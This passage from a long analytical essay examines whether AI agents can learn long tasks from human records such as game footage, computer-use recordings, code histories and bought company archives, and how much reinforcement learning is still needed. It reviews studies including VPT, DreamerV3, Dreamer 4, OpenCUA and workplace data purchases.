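Suppose a manual shows that an old buffer solution leads to faint bands 90% of the time. Separate posts show that researchers repeat an experiment 80% of the time after faint bands and 10% of the time after clear ones. No text mentions both old buffer and repeated experiments. If the buffer affects the decision only through the bands, the chance that old buffer leads to a repeat is still easy to calculate:

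0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, tested whether language models can infer how two variables are related without having seen them together in training. They built artificial worlds of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, with random links through which some variables influence others. Each training example gave the values in one small neighbourhood of linked variables. The researchers picked pairs of variables that strongly depended on each other without being directly linked, and kept some of these pairs from ever appearing together in training. They then gave the model the value of one variable in such a pair and asked how likely the other was to be 1.

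The model's direct answers were poor. When it generated values for other variables before answering, its answers came close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens of training. It chose the intermediate variables itself, and 70% of the time they included everything needed to connect the pair. A second model saw nearly all the variables in every training example, including the pairs in question, and answered directly. It needed more than three times as much training to do as well.

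This experiment supports the second premise better than the others here, because it suggests that a complete log might be unnecessary and even an inefficient way to learn. But the fragments have to overlap, and each has to cover things that influence one another. When Prystawski and colleagues grouped variables that had little to do with each other, the model never reliably learned the individual steps. Instead, its estimates reflected how often the target variable was 1 overall, regardless of the value given for the other variable.

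Real records probably meet these conditions for only some parts of a project. People complain about bad antibodies online, often with enough detail for someone else to recognise the problem. Far fewer explain why they gave up on a line of research after five months, what they had seen by then and what they did next. If no text covers that step, a model can't infer it by combining texts about the steps before and after. The artificial worlds were also much simpler than a laboratory, with no plans or goals and only 100 variables to describe everything that could happen.

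### Long documents and distant passages

Books and long reports could supply the connections that fragments lack. Most web pages are short, but a few long documents can make up a good share of the text. If a collection has 1,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each and one book of 100,000 tokens, the book is about 0.1% of the documents but 9% of the tokens. Developers have to train on long stretches of text for a model to learn these connections. Ruan and colleagues used stretches of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, so their model could not have connected the first chapter of a book with the last.

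Researchers can measure how far the parts of a long text depend on each other. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, cut passages in half and estimated how much the first half X helps to predict the second half Y. The quantity is called mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the average surprise of the second half on its own, and H(Y | X) is its average surprise for a reader who has seen the first half. The researchers used the large language model Llama 3.1 405B as the reader, with books from before 1919 and Wikipedia articles as the text. In both kinds of text, the mutual information grew in proportion to L^β, a power of the passage length L, over thousands of tokens.

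Earlier estimates of the exponent β range from about 0.5, from passages of up to 100 characters, to about 0.95, from a method that probably overestimates it. Doubling the length of a passage multiplies the shared information by 1.4 if β is 0.5 and by 1.9 if it is 0.95. In either case, longer texts keep providing new information about how distant parts fit together, and training a model to predict them encourages it to keep track of that information. The ability to use something from thousands of words ago is useful in a long task.

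A text can have long-range dependencies without recording how its author produced it. A novelist who names a character on page 3 will probably use the name on page 300, whether she wrote the book straight through or threw away eleven drafts. If two biologists publish the same paper word for word, one after two years of setbacks and the other after three lucky months, the mutual information between the first and second halves is the same for both papers, even though the work behind them was very different.

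Conversely, an honest laboratory notebook may have little mutual information between its March and September entries, because the March experiments failed and had no effect on later work. It would still be a much better record of process than the paper. Chen and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Their theory concerns the capacity to capture long-range dependencies, and they say it doesn't address reasoning or knowledge of the world. Their measurements also stop at thousands of tokens, far short of the 45 million estimated above for two years of work.

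### Archives that preserve the mistakes

Some public archives do contain errors and corrections in the order in which they happened. They differ in what they keep:

| Archive | What it preserves | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Version history of a program | Each saved state of the code, with a date, an author and a short message | Attempts the programmer deleted before saving, and what she read or ran |
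| Issue thread | A report of a fault, guesses at the cause and often a fix | Private conversations and the work between comments |
| Wikipedia edit history | Saved revisions, reversals and short summaries, with arguments on the talk page | The reading behind an edit, and drafts written elsewhere |
| Forum build log | Dated posts about a long project, with setbacks and other people's advice | Dull steps, and the endings of projects that people quietly abandoned |
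| Diary | Plans, doubts and reasons, as they seemed at the time | Exact actions, and usually any public copy |

For software, version histories look like the most useful record. If the engineer saved her work every evening, the difference between Tuesday's code and Wednesday's shows the redesign, and a message such as "fix double charge on plan switch" gives the reason. However, many programmers combine a week of saves into one clean change before sharing it, which leaves a record of the result but not of the process. The history also has to reach the model in the right form, and a model developer who collects only the latest version of each program gets none of it.

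Issue threads and talk pages record some of the reasoning that a list of changes lacks, because people have to explain themselves to others. When a maintainer replies that a proposed fix will break something else, the thread contains an error, the reason it is an error, and often a second attempt. These exchanges resemble the backtracking that Gandhi and colleagues found to be rare in mathematical text. Most threads concern one fault, though, and contain little about how someone planned a project or decided what to leave out. Build logs and diaries contain more of this, since a single author may write about one piece of work for months.

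It is hard to say how much process these archives record in total. The number of saved changes or Wikipedia edits would be a poor guide, because it includes spelling corrections, automatic updates and the removal of vandalism. A better estimate would come from sampling the archives for specific behaviour, such as abandoning an approach and giving a reason. Gandhi and colleagues did roughly this when they ran a classifier on 200,000 documents, but only for mathematics.

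Archives that cover a long period also tend to record little detail. At three tokens per second, an eight-hour day is about 90,000 tokens of experience, and a saved change with a one-line message might preserve a few hundred. A model could use the engineer's five evening saves to practise predicting Wednesday's code from Tuesday's, but the saves would omit the steps that led her to the double charge, such as which test she ran, what number looked wrong and where she looked next. Keystroke logs, which Cotra listed in 2022 among the possible data for training coding models, would preserve many of these steps. They would help much less with the yeast work, because most of it happens away from a keyboard.

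## Learning from recorded gameplay before reinforcement learning

Video games allow a more direct test than most fields do of the claim that a model needs little reinforcement learning once it has learned from human records. Players act only through the controls, and people have published an enormous amount of footage of themselves playing. Researchers can also restart a game as often as they like and score each attempt automatically. They can therefore train one program with human recordings and another without, and compare how far each gets.

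The results partly support the claim. In the best-known experiment, a program pretrained on recordings of human play learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft, while one trained without them learned almost nothing. But the pretrained program still needed over 200,000 hours of its own play, with rewards at every stage of the task. Another program later found diamonds with no human data, after researchers simplified the controls.

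### Demonstrations before Minecraft

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses rooms full of traps and enemies to collect keys and treasure. Points come so rarely that a program pressing buttons at random hardly ever scores. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI addressed this with one recorded human game. They started the program near the end of the recording, where a few correct moves led to a reward, and moved the starting point earlier as it improved, so it never had to go long without a reward. The program used the recording only for starting points and did not copy the player's actions. This method works only if the trainer can restore an earlier state exactly, which is easy with an Atari game and much harder with a week's work that involves other people.

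AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, learned to imitate replays of human games before it began reinforcement learning, and a penalty then discouraged it from straying too far from human play. To test how much the human data contributed, DeepMind also trained players without it, and they were far weaker. The human data was clearly valuable, but AlphaStar still went through a large amount of reinforcement learning after the imitation phase, the 400,000 subjective years of play that Cotra counted.

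### From video to actions

StarCraft replays store every command, but most game recordings are plain video. They don't show which keys the player pressed, so behaviour cloning has no actions to copy. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya et al., 2022) presented a way to fill in the missing actions. The team, mostly at OpenAI, worked with Minecraft, a game in which players dig up blocks and make tools from the materials. Their program used a mouse and keyboard, as a person would, and chose an action 20 times a second.

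The researchers first paid contractors to play while software recorded every keypress and mouse movement. With 1,962 hours of these recordings they trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which action the player took from the frames before and after it. For an action aₜ in a clip of T frames, o₁ to o_T, it estimates

p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)

whereas a policy has only the frames up to that moment:

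π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

Later frames make it much easier to infer the player's actions. If a tree trunk is intact in one frame and broken a few seconds later, the player must have been holding down the attack button. A policy that has only the first frame must predict whether the player will chop the tree down or walk past it.

On recordings held back from training, the inverse dynamics model predicted 90.6% of keypresses correctly and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement. It needed roughly a hundredth of the data that a policy needed to predict actions equally well. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings, costing about $2,000, would have been enough.

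The team then searched the web and found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video. Many clips had the player's face or a channel logo over the picture, or showed other versions of the game. A filter trained on 8,800 labelled images cut the collection to about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled these with actions, and a 500-million-parameter network learned to predict each action from the preceding frames. Training took about nine days on 720 GPUs. Paying contractors to record a similar amount of play would have cost millions of dollars.

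Human players do nothing in 35% of frames, because they are waiting, thinking or away from the keyboard. Early versions of the policy cloned from their gameplay picked up this habit and were often idle more than 95% of the time. The researchers solved this by deleting idle frames from the training data.

The finished clone could chop down trees, turn logs into planks and build a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 50 seconds and 970 actions. It also swam, hunted animals and explored villages. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44. After further cloning on recordings of contractors building houses, it made 213 times as many tables and also made stone tools, which take a person about 2.3 minutes. In runs with different amounts of video, models made no crafting tables until they had trained on more than 5,000 hours, and they made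 stone tools only when they had trained on the full 70,000 hours before the house-building recordings.

Cloning therefore produced competence over tasks of a minute or two, after training on thousands of videos in which people did much longer ones.

### Reinforcement learning from the cloned policy

The researchers next set the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world, which was far beyond the clone's ability. A player first collects wood to make a wooden pickaxe, then mines stone to make a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. The player smelts the ore into ingots in a furnace to make an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds. The whole sequence usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions.

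The program earned a reward for each item along the way. It also paid a penalty for drifting from the cloned policy:

penalty = ρ × KL(π_clone, π)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. The factor ρ began at 0.2 and shrank slightly after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, ending at around 0.03. Early on, the penalty protected what the clone had learned, and as it weakened, the policy became freer to depart from human habits. The penalty also replaced a standard bonus that encourages random actions, so when the policy had no evidence that one action was better than another, it did roughly what a person might do.

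Baker and colleagues compared four ways of starting:

| Start of reinforcement learning | Reward reached | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | Almost none | Occasional sticks from breaking leaves |
| Policy cloned from all the web video | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| The same, cloned further on video of early play | About 25 | Diamond pickaxes |
| Early-play policy, with no penalty for drifting | Stalled early | Crafting tables |

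The best version made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of ten-minute episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The figures for people with the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%. Each row of the table comes from one training run, but chance is unlikely to explain such wide gaps.

The random network failed at the first step, getting a log, which requires holding down the attack button for 60 actions in a row while facing a tree. A program that presses the button half the time has a one in 2⁶⁰ chance of holding it that long, or about one in a billion billion. The cloned policy had been trained on gameplay in which people did this constantly, so its first attempts earned rewards that reinforcement learning could build on.

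It is harder to say whether the reinforcement learning that followed was "little", as the argument's fourth premise requires. It used 80 GPUs for about six days, roughly 7% of the GPU-days spent on cloning. However, the network was half the size of the largest clone, and running the game also took about 57,000 ordinary processors. The program played about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, or 233,000 hours. That is more than three times as long as all the human play it had learned from, so by the amount of experience, most of the learning was still trial and error.

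### How far the item rewards shortened the task

The goal was to make a diamond pickaxe, but the program also earned points for items it collected along the way. Each kind of wooden or stone item was worth up to 1 point. Coal and torches were worth up to 2 points each, and iron ore, iron ingots and the iron pickaxe up to 4 each. Three diamonds were worth 8 points together, and the diamond pickaxe was worth 8. A player who collected everything on the list once would score 40 points, 32 of them before making the diamond pickaxe.

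The training algorithm also discounted later rewards, multiplying their value by 0.999 for each action of delay. A reward 1,000 actions (50 seconds) away counted for about 37% of its full value, and one 10,000 actions away counted for less than 0.005%. Cotra inferred the horizons of earlier game-playing programs from their settings. A similar inference here gives a horizon of about 50 seconds, for a task that takes people over 20 minutes.

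The rewards were still sparse in places. People often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe, and the program received no reward during that search. Some rewards also encouraged actions that made later steps harder. Once the program has a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to earn the reward for stone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind, but it needs a crafting table to make the next tool, a stone pickaxe.

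The experiment therefore didn't test whether a cloned policy can learn a long task from feedback given only at the end. Neither cloned policy could make a wooden pickaxe before reinforcement learning. If only the diamond pickaxe had earned points, practically every early episode would have scored zero, leaving the program no successes to learn from. The rewards for intermediate items divided the task into stages, and starting from the clone allowed the program to get from one stage to the next.

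Even after pretraining, the policy needed some chance of reaching the next stage. The policy cloned from all the web video stopped at iron ingots, probably because it almost never smelted iron even when it had the materials. A further round of cloning on early play got it past this point. *How a pretrained start reduces the number of episodes needed* covers how the number of episodes depends on the initial chance of success.

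Minecraft's fixed recipes also made the stages easy to choose. The researchers worked backwards from the diamond pickaxe and listed everything it required. Nobody could list the stages of the engineer's week in advance, because they depended on learning that the first design would charge customers twice.

### Forgetting what people taught

The run without the penalty started from the same policy as the best run and had the same rewards, yet it never learned to make anything beyond the four items that the policy could already make. The likely cause is forgetting. Early in training, the program mostly practised chopping wood, and each update changed parameters that it would also need for smelting iron. Because no smelting took place in those episodes, nothing corrected these changes, and the program had lost the knowledge by the time smelting would have been useful.

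In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) divide the situations in a task into close ones, which a policy meets from the start, and far ones, which it can reach only by getting through the close ones. A pretrained policy may be good at the far situations but bad at the close ones, or decent at both but prone to small early mistakes that stop it from reaching the far ones. In either case, during fine-tuning it practises the close situations and gets worse at the far ones.

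Their largest experiment used NetHack, a game of randomly generated dungeons in which the player fights, finds food and casts spells. They started with a policy that other researchers had cloned from 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, the best rule-based program for the game. Because the demonstrations came from software, the experiment is about how easily cloned skills are lost in general, not about the quality of human records. The clone scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first dungeon level, although AutoAscend often did.

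Ordinary reinforcement learning made the clone worse, and it didn't recover. With a penalty for departing from the original policy, it passed 10,000 points, twice the previous best for a neural network. Wołczyk and colleagues tested several ways of protecting old skills, and two of them differ in an instructive way:

- **Kickstarting** compares the new policy with the original one in situations that the new policy reaches. The VPT penalty works like this.
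- **Rehearsal by behaviour cloning** makes the comparison in stored situations from the original training, including ones that the new policy hasn't reached yet.

Kickstarting gave the best overall score in NetHack, but rehearsal better preserved a skill needed deeper in the dungeon. Some levels require the player to push boxes onto targets, a puzzle that earns nothing immediately but leads to valuable equipment. The program didn't reach these levels early in training, so kickstarting couldn't preserve its ability to solve them.

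In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall. The starting policy could already do the last two tasks, but after ordinary reinforcement learning it did no better than a network trained from scratch. With rehearsal, it completed all four tasks in 80% of attempts.

These results qualify the argument, because a prior that contains the right skills can still fail to reduce reinforcement learning if training destroys those skills before the agent uses them. The penalty that protects the skills is a fairly simple remedy, but it also protects bad habits, and Wołczyk and colleagues warn that it can stop a poor starting policy from improving. They also tested only networks with at most a billion parameters, which are far smaller than current language models.

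### Diamonds without human data

DreamerV3, a program from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, is the main counterexample to the view that learning to play Minecraft requires recordings of human play. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) reported in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that it learned to collect diamonds from scratch. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

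DreamerV3 plays the game and uses the results to train a world model, a network that predicts what the program will observe and what reward it will get after each action. A second network, the policy, then trains in stretches of about 15 steps simulated by the world model. A critic estimates the rewards that would come after each stretch ends.

All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. That many steps is about 1,400 hours of play at 20 steps a second, less than a hundredth of what VPT used in reinforcement learning. Each run took about nine days on one GPU. Three other algorithms that also learned from scratch found no diamonds in the same number of steps.

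DreamerV3 had much easier controls, however. It chose among 25 actions and could craft an item with a single command, whereas VPT had to open a menu and drag materials into place with the mouse. The researchers also sped up mining so blocks broke within a few steps. They estimate that breaking one block at normal speed could take 400 correct choices in a row, which a policy with 25 equally likely actions would have about a one in 10⁵⁶⁰ chance of making. They describe this as impossible to discover "without priors of how humans use computers".

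DreamerV3 received an exact count of every item it was carrying, in addition to the screen image. It also got a reward for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, much as VPT did. Even with this help, it found diamonds in only 0.4% of half-hour episodes by the end of training.

The two experiments are compatible. Using normal controls, VPT learned from human video to hold down buttons and work through menus, which it would almost never have discovered through random exploration. DreamerV3's designers made most of those skills unnecessary. In both cases people used rewards to set the order of the stages, so neither program had to learn from human records how to plan a twenty-minute task. The strongest evidence for the value of recordings in Minecraft is therefore about actions lasting a few seconds.

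DreamerV3 also separates two premises of the argument that usually go together. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the world model from learning to reconstruct its observations, performance fell sharply across a set of 14 tasks. Removing the influence of rewards on the world model mattered much less. Most of what DreamerV3 learned about its environment therefore came from prediction, which provides feedback at every step, as the first premise states. But it was predicting the results of its own play and used no human recordings.

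### Learning from recordings alone

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 without letting it play Minecraft. Its only gameplay data was the 2,541 hours that OpenAI's contractors had recorded for VPT. The agent used the normal mouse and keyboard controls and mined at normal speed.

The researchers first trained a network as a world model, which predicted the next frames of the recordings from the players' actions. They then trained it to clone those actions and to predict when an item on the route would earn a reward. Finally, they used reinforcement learning inside the world model to improve the cloned policy, starting from situations in the recordings. A penalty kept the new policy close to the cloned one.

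In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, Dreamer 4 made stone pickaxes more than 90% of the time and iron pickaxes 29% of the time. It found diamonds in 0.7% of episodes, or about seven. A fixed series of prompts specified which item to pursue next, so it didn't have to work out the order of the stages.

| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | About 70,000 hours of web video, and 1,962 hours with actions | None | 2,541 hours with actions |
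| Play in the real game during training | About 233,000 hours | About 1,400 hours | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | 25 actions, with crafting commands and fast mining | Mouse and keyboard |
| Length of an episode | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

VPT was far more reliable than Dreamer 4, and in a sixth of the time, but only after an enormous amount of reinforcement learning in the game. Before that, the cloned policy did much worse than Dreamer 4. In Hafner's tests, it made sticks in 53% of episodes and hardly ever got further.

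Hafner and colleagues describe this as beating VPT's cloned policy with 100 times less data. That figure counts all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI found, but VPT trained only on the 70,000 hours that passed its filter, so the ratio is closer to 28. Even simple behaviour cloning on the contractors' recordings did better than the VPT policy in these tests. This is surprising because Baker and colleagues had found the recordings far more useful for labelling web video than for training a policy directly. Newer training methods and the greater accuracy of recorded actions over inferred ones may each explain part of the reversal.

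The researchers also tested the effects of cloning and reinforcement learning separately. One policy started from Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, and then cloned the relevant recordings. It made iron pickaxes in 11% of episodes. Starting from Dreamer 4's world model before cloning worked better, so learning to predict the game was more useful than much broader pretraining. Reinforcement learning inside the world model improved the policy further, most on the hardest items, and helped it reach each item faster.

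Dreamer 4 is good evidence that recordings can replace practice in the real environment, which matters for robots that might break things while learning. It is weaker evidence that they can replace reinforcement learning, because the policy still learned by trial and error in simulation, which required computation, and it did worse without that training.

Dreamer 4 may also need few records of actions. Hafner and colleagues trained a version of its world model with actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours. It predicted the effects of actions almost as accurately as a model trained with all of them, with 85% of the improvement that the full set of actions gave on one measure of image quality and 100% on another. A world model trained with actions only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, and with video alone from two other regions, also predicted the effects of actions fairly well in those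 regions. However, these tests measured image accuracy, and a policy trained using such a model might still play badly.

### Agents for many games

More recent projects train one policy on many games and test it on others. These projects are more relevant to the argument, since a developer cannot save much on a new task if each task requires its own recordings.

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) cloned 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games. It used videos in which players show a picture of their controller on screen, with each button lighting up as they press it. According to *Cortex* (2026), a paper on cloning play in the shooting game Quake, one model finds the controller in the video and reads off the buttons, so NitroGen doesn't need an inverse dynamics model. On games absent from its training, NitroGen's success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms,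 than that of a model trained from scratch. A 52% increase would raise a success rate of 20% to about 30%. This is a useful gain, but much smaller than the difference in VPT, where the random network learned almost nothing.

Other developers record the controls directly. *Cortex* describes P2P, an agent with a public collection of over 8,300 hours of human play. Less than 1% of its training data shows people correcting the agent. These corrections show the agent how to recover from situations caused by its own mistakes, which rarely appear in ordinary recordings of good play.

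ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) used much more data, over 500 billion tokens, and the same set of mouse and keyboard actions for every game. Its developers report twice the previous best success rate in Minecraft and close to human performance on web games that it hadn't trained on. They also report that it outperformed the general-purpose models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet in shooting games. The data included the actions of AI agents as well as people, so the results don't show how much human play contributed.

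Several of these systems still use reinforcement learning. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes an agent that learned first from about 2,400 hours of play, partly in the role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail, then from about 1,000 hours of play with written annotations, and finally by practising in the game with rewards that the game could verify. VPT used the same order. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Google DeepMind system that combines the language model Gemini with an agent that follows instructions in three-dimensional worlds. The system can work in worlds it hasn't trained in, and it improves from experience that it generates itself.

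Demonstrations can also come from scripted programs. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), software generates new games to train particular skills, scripted experts play them, and a policy learns by cloning the experts' play. The method requires no new human recordings and no reinforcement learning in the game the policy will eventually play. But each expert needs a script, which is feasible to write for a small artificial game and much less feasible for a task that nobody knows how to break down.

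Long tasks remain difficult even for agents with a strong start. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on models that process text and images, describes an agent that tried to collect resources in a Minecraft clone. The agent's individual actions were sensible and brought it closer to the target, but it never completed the task.

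## Recorded computer work as training data

People do most office work with a mouse and keyboard, as they do when playing a video game, so software can record almost every action. Developers have trained agents on such recordings, much as OpenAI did with Minecraft, and the agents got better at tasks that take a person a few minutes, but much of the training data came from other AI models. Some companies now record their own staff or buy the files of failed businesses. Buyers often use these files to build practice environments for reinforcement learning, which models should hardly need if pretraining on human-generated data can substitute for it.

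### What a recording misses

A full trace of the engineer's Wednesday would include the test she ran for a customer switching plans, the two charges in its output, the files she opened next and the code she deleted. It would include the computer's response to every command, so a model could learn to predict her next action from what she could see at the time. It would also show her correcting her mistakes, even a mistyped file name.

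Suppose she stopped typing for eleven minutes before deleting the code. She decided on the redesign in those minutes, but the recording shows only a still screen. She may have considered letting the payment company handle subscriptions, then dropped the idea because of something a colleague said at lunch. The trace contains neither the idea nor the conversation. It also ends on Friday, so if the yearly subscriptions fail to renew twelve months later, a model trained on her week will still have learned to copy the design that caused the failure.

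OpenAI deleted idle frames from its Minecraft recordings because the cloned policy had learned to stand still. But in recordings of office work, the same filter would remove the pauses that are the only sign someone was thinking.

Company archives have less detail but cover more time. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trade in such archives, gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. An IT ticket describes the problem, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email gives the solution, and the code's version history contains the repair. Linked together, these records show much of what the engineers did and why. An archive that runs for years could also include the complaints about failed renewals, though not what anyone clicked or read in between.

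### Learning from demonstrations and tutorials

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, built a recorder that runs in the background on a person's own computer. It captures the screen, the mouse and keyboard signals, and a structured description of the buttons and text on display. Paid annotators used it to record 22,625 tasks, such as inserting a table into a slide. A single task can produce thousands of raw signals, so the researchers' software merged them into meaningful steps, an average of 18.6 per task. Just before a click, the pointer is already on the correct button, which would show a model where to click, so the researchers used a screenshot from before the mouse began to move.

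A model trained to clone just the actions in 27,000 recordings completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks such as reopening a closed browser tab. The researchers then had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write reasoning for each step, including what had changed on the screen, whether the previous step was a mistake and what to do next. With this reasoning and some other changes to the training, a model trained on the same number of recordings completed 18.5%.

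This result casts some doubt on the second premise, because people's recorded actions were of little use until a model added reasoning to them. Claude also knew which action the person had taken when it explained each choice. That is easy when someone clicks "Insert" to add a table, but for the engineer's eleven-minute pause, Claude would have had only the same still screen. The student may also have learned something about using computers from Claude, and the comparison can't separate this from what it learned from people.

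Earlier projects had asked for flawless demonstrations, but Wang and colleagues kept recordings in which annotators made mistakes. They trained the model to copy the steps that corrected the mistakes, but not the mistakes themselves. This gives the model some practice at noticing that a task has gone wrong, which the polished text discussed earlier rarely provides.

Their largest model completed 45.0% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, compared with 5.0% for the general-purpose model it started from. They used no reinforcement learning, which supports the argument. But they also trained the model on general text and images and on 8,000 attempts generated by OpenAI's o3 together with another model. Most of the benchmark's tasks take fewer than 50 actions, so the result applies to work lasting minutes rather than weeks.

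Recording annotators is expensive, and people have already published many videos of themselves using software. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu et al., 2025) collected YouTube tutorials and labelled the actions with an inverse dynamics model, the kind of network that OpenAI used on Minecraft video. The 39,000 tutorials yielded 1.52 million steps, or about 26 billion tokens of training data. GPT-5 wrote a short reason for each step, using the presenter's commentary and the screen before and after the action.

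The labels were often missing or wrong. On recordings with known inputs, the network found 76% of clicks but only 8% of single key presses, which often leave little trace on the screen. Reviewers checked 500 labels from other tutorials and judged details such as click location or typed text to be right about 66% of the time.

Training on the video tutorials still helped. A model trained only on human-annotated examples completed 9.3% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, whether it had 20 steps or 50. A model trained on the tutorials first completed 14.1% in 20 steps and 15.8% in 50. Lu and colleagues attribute the benefit from extra steps to the length of the video demonstrations, which averaged 39 steps. That is plausible, but this model also trained on 26 billion more tokens, many of them from text that included reasons written by GPT-5. Using half the video data gave 13.3%, so the second half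 added less than the first.

Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a purer attempt to learn from human actions. The company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings and used it to label the actions in 11 million hours of screen video. Its agent, FDM-1, learned from part of that video to predict the next key press or mouse movement directly from video, without written reasoning and without starting from a language model. Apart from labeling errors, the actions it learned to copy were ones people had taken.

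If FDM-1 worked well on long tasks, it would support the second premise better than OpenCUA or VideoAgentTrek does. Standard Intelligence has shown it shaping a gear in design software, finding a bug in a mock banking app and, after less than an hour of extra driving data, steering a car. But the company reports only internal tests, with no score on a public benchmark. In those tests, training on automatically labelled video produced better mouse control than training on the contractors' recordings, but worse typing. None of the tests or demonstrations involves days of work.

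### Learning from the history of code

Software developers leave a different kind of record in public version histories. Researchers have used these histories for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which a model continues to train on next-token prediction, using selected data.

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a mid-training collection with two main parts. The larger part contains 68.6 billion tokens reconstructed from public code and the changes people made to it. The researchers tried to present the information in the order a programmer would see it, with the existing files before the change. However, these changes omit most of the work between one version and the next.

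The other part contains 3.1 billion tokens from an AI agent that attempted software tasks, ran real tests and read the results. These records include error messages and the agent's responses to them, but no human work beyond the original tasks. The human part contains the work of experienced programmers but leaves out most of their failures. *daVinci-Dev* reports that the two parts together gave better results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, than the earlier Kimi-Dev method, using 73.1 billion tokens instead of about 150 billion. Because the comparison is between whole collections, it doesn't show how much the human part contributed.

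*Kimi-Dev* (2025) first trains a model in a fixed workflow, where it practises skills such as finding a bug and repairing the code, and then adapts it to work as an agent that chooses its own commands. The paper concludes that the first stage teaches skills that carry over and makes the adaptation more efficient. This resembles the argument's claim about starting from a pretrained model, but people designed the workflow, so the model did not have to learn from records how programmers organise a repair.

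Human records play a smaller part in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), from Alibaba. Its training data combines web pages and Wikipedia with records of tool use, such as search results, and attempts that the developers discarded while training earlier models. An agent can learn by predicting another agent's search for information, which supports the first premise. But the paper is weak evidence on whether human records contain enough of the process, because the earlier agents had already done some of the trial and error.

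### What companies record and buy

Meta has tried to collect the most detailed kind of record from its own employees. In April 2026, iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes* described internal memos, seen by Reuters, about the company's Model Capability Initiative. The program records mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and takes occasional screenshots. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company would use the data to train models. The skills named in the memos were small, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

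More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the program. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to a memo described in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) reported that Meta suspended the program in June 2026 because employees' data had become visible across the company. The program still had not restarted in October, according to *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work* (2026), a newsletter that cites Business Insider. Meta's data collection is confirmed, but no published result connects the data to a better model.

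The best-documented purchase is Google's $10 million deal for the internal data of Spirit Airlines, which a bankruptcy judge approved in November 2026, according to CNA's *US bankruptcy judge approves Spirit Airlines data sale to Google*. Google has said it plans to use the data for product development and AI training. The archive on offer contained about 100 million emails, 500 million chat records and 30 million lines of code, along with project management records, according to Outlook Business' *Google To Buy Bankrupt Spirit Airlines' Business Data For $10 Mn*.

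An archive like this could connect decisions with consequences that arrived months later. But Google agreed to stricter removal of personal details and gave up some categories of data, including employees' safety and disciplinary records (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*). Those exclusions protect employees, though they may also remove some of the clearest evidence of what went wrong.

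Smaller firms sell their records too. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) summarises the magazine's report that SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups shut down, has handled more than 150 data deals. The data company Mercor offered the startup Warmly up to $300,000 for its chats, code history and meeting transcripts, but Warmly's founder refused, according to 财联社.

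Buyers can also use these records for reinforcement learning instead of training a model to imitate them. The same summary reports that Surge AI buys data to build "reinforcement-learning gyms", simulated workplaces where agents practise tasks. Jacobs writes in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* that leaders at Anthropic have discussed spending up to $1 billion on such environments. A developer with the online shop's messages and code could recreate the project as it stood on Tuesday, ask an agent to finish it and check whether customers get charged twice. The agent would still learn from its own attempts, so using the records this way makes reinforcement learning more realistic but not shorter.

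According to the magazine, no company has published tests comparing real workplace data with the alternatives. High prices show that buyers expect the records to be useful, but the buyers could be wrong, or could value the records only as material for practice environments.

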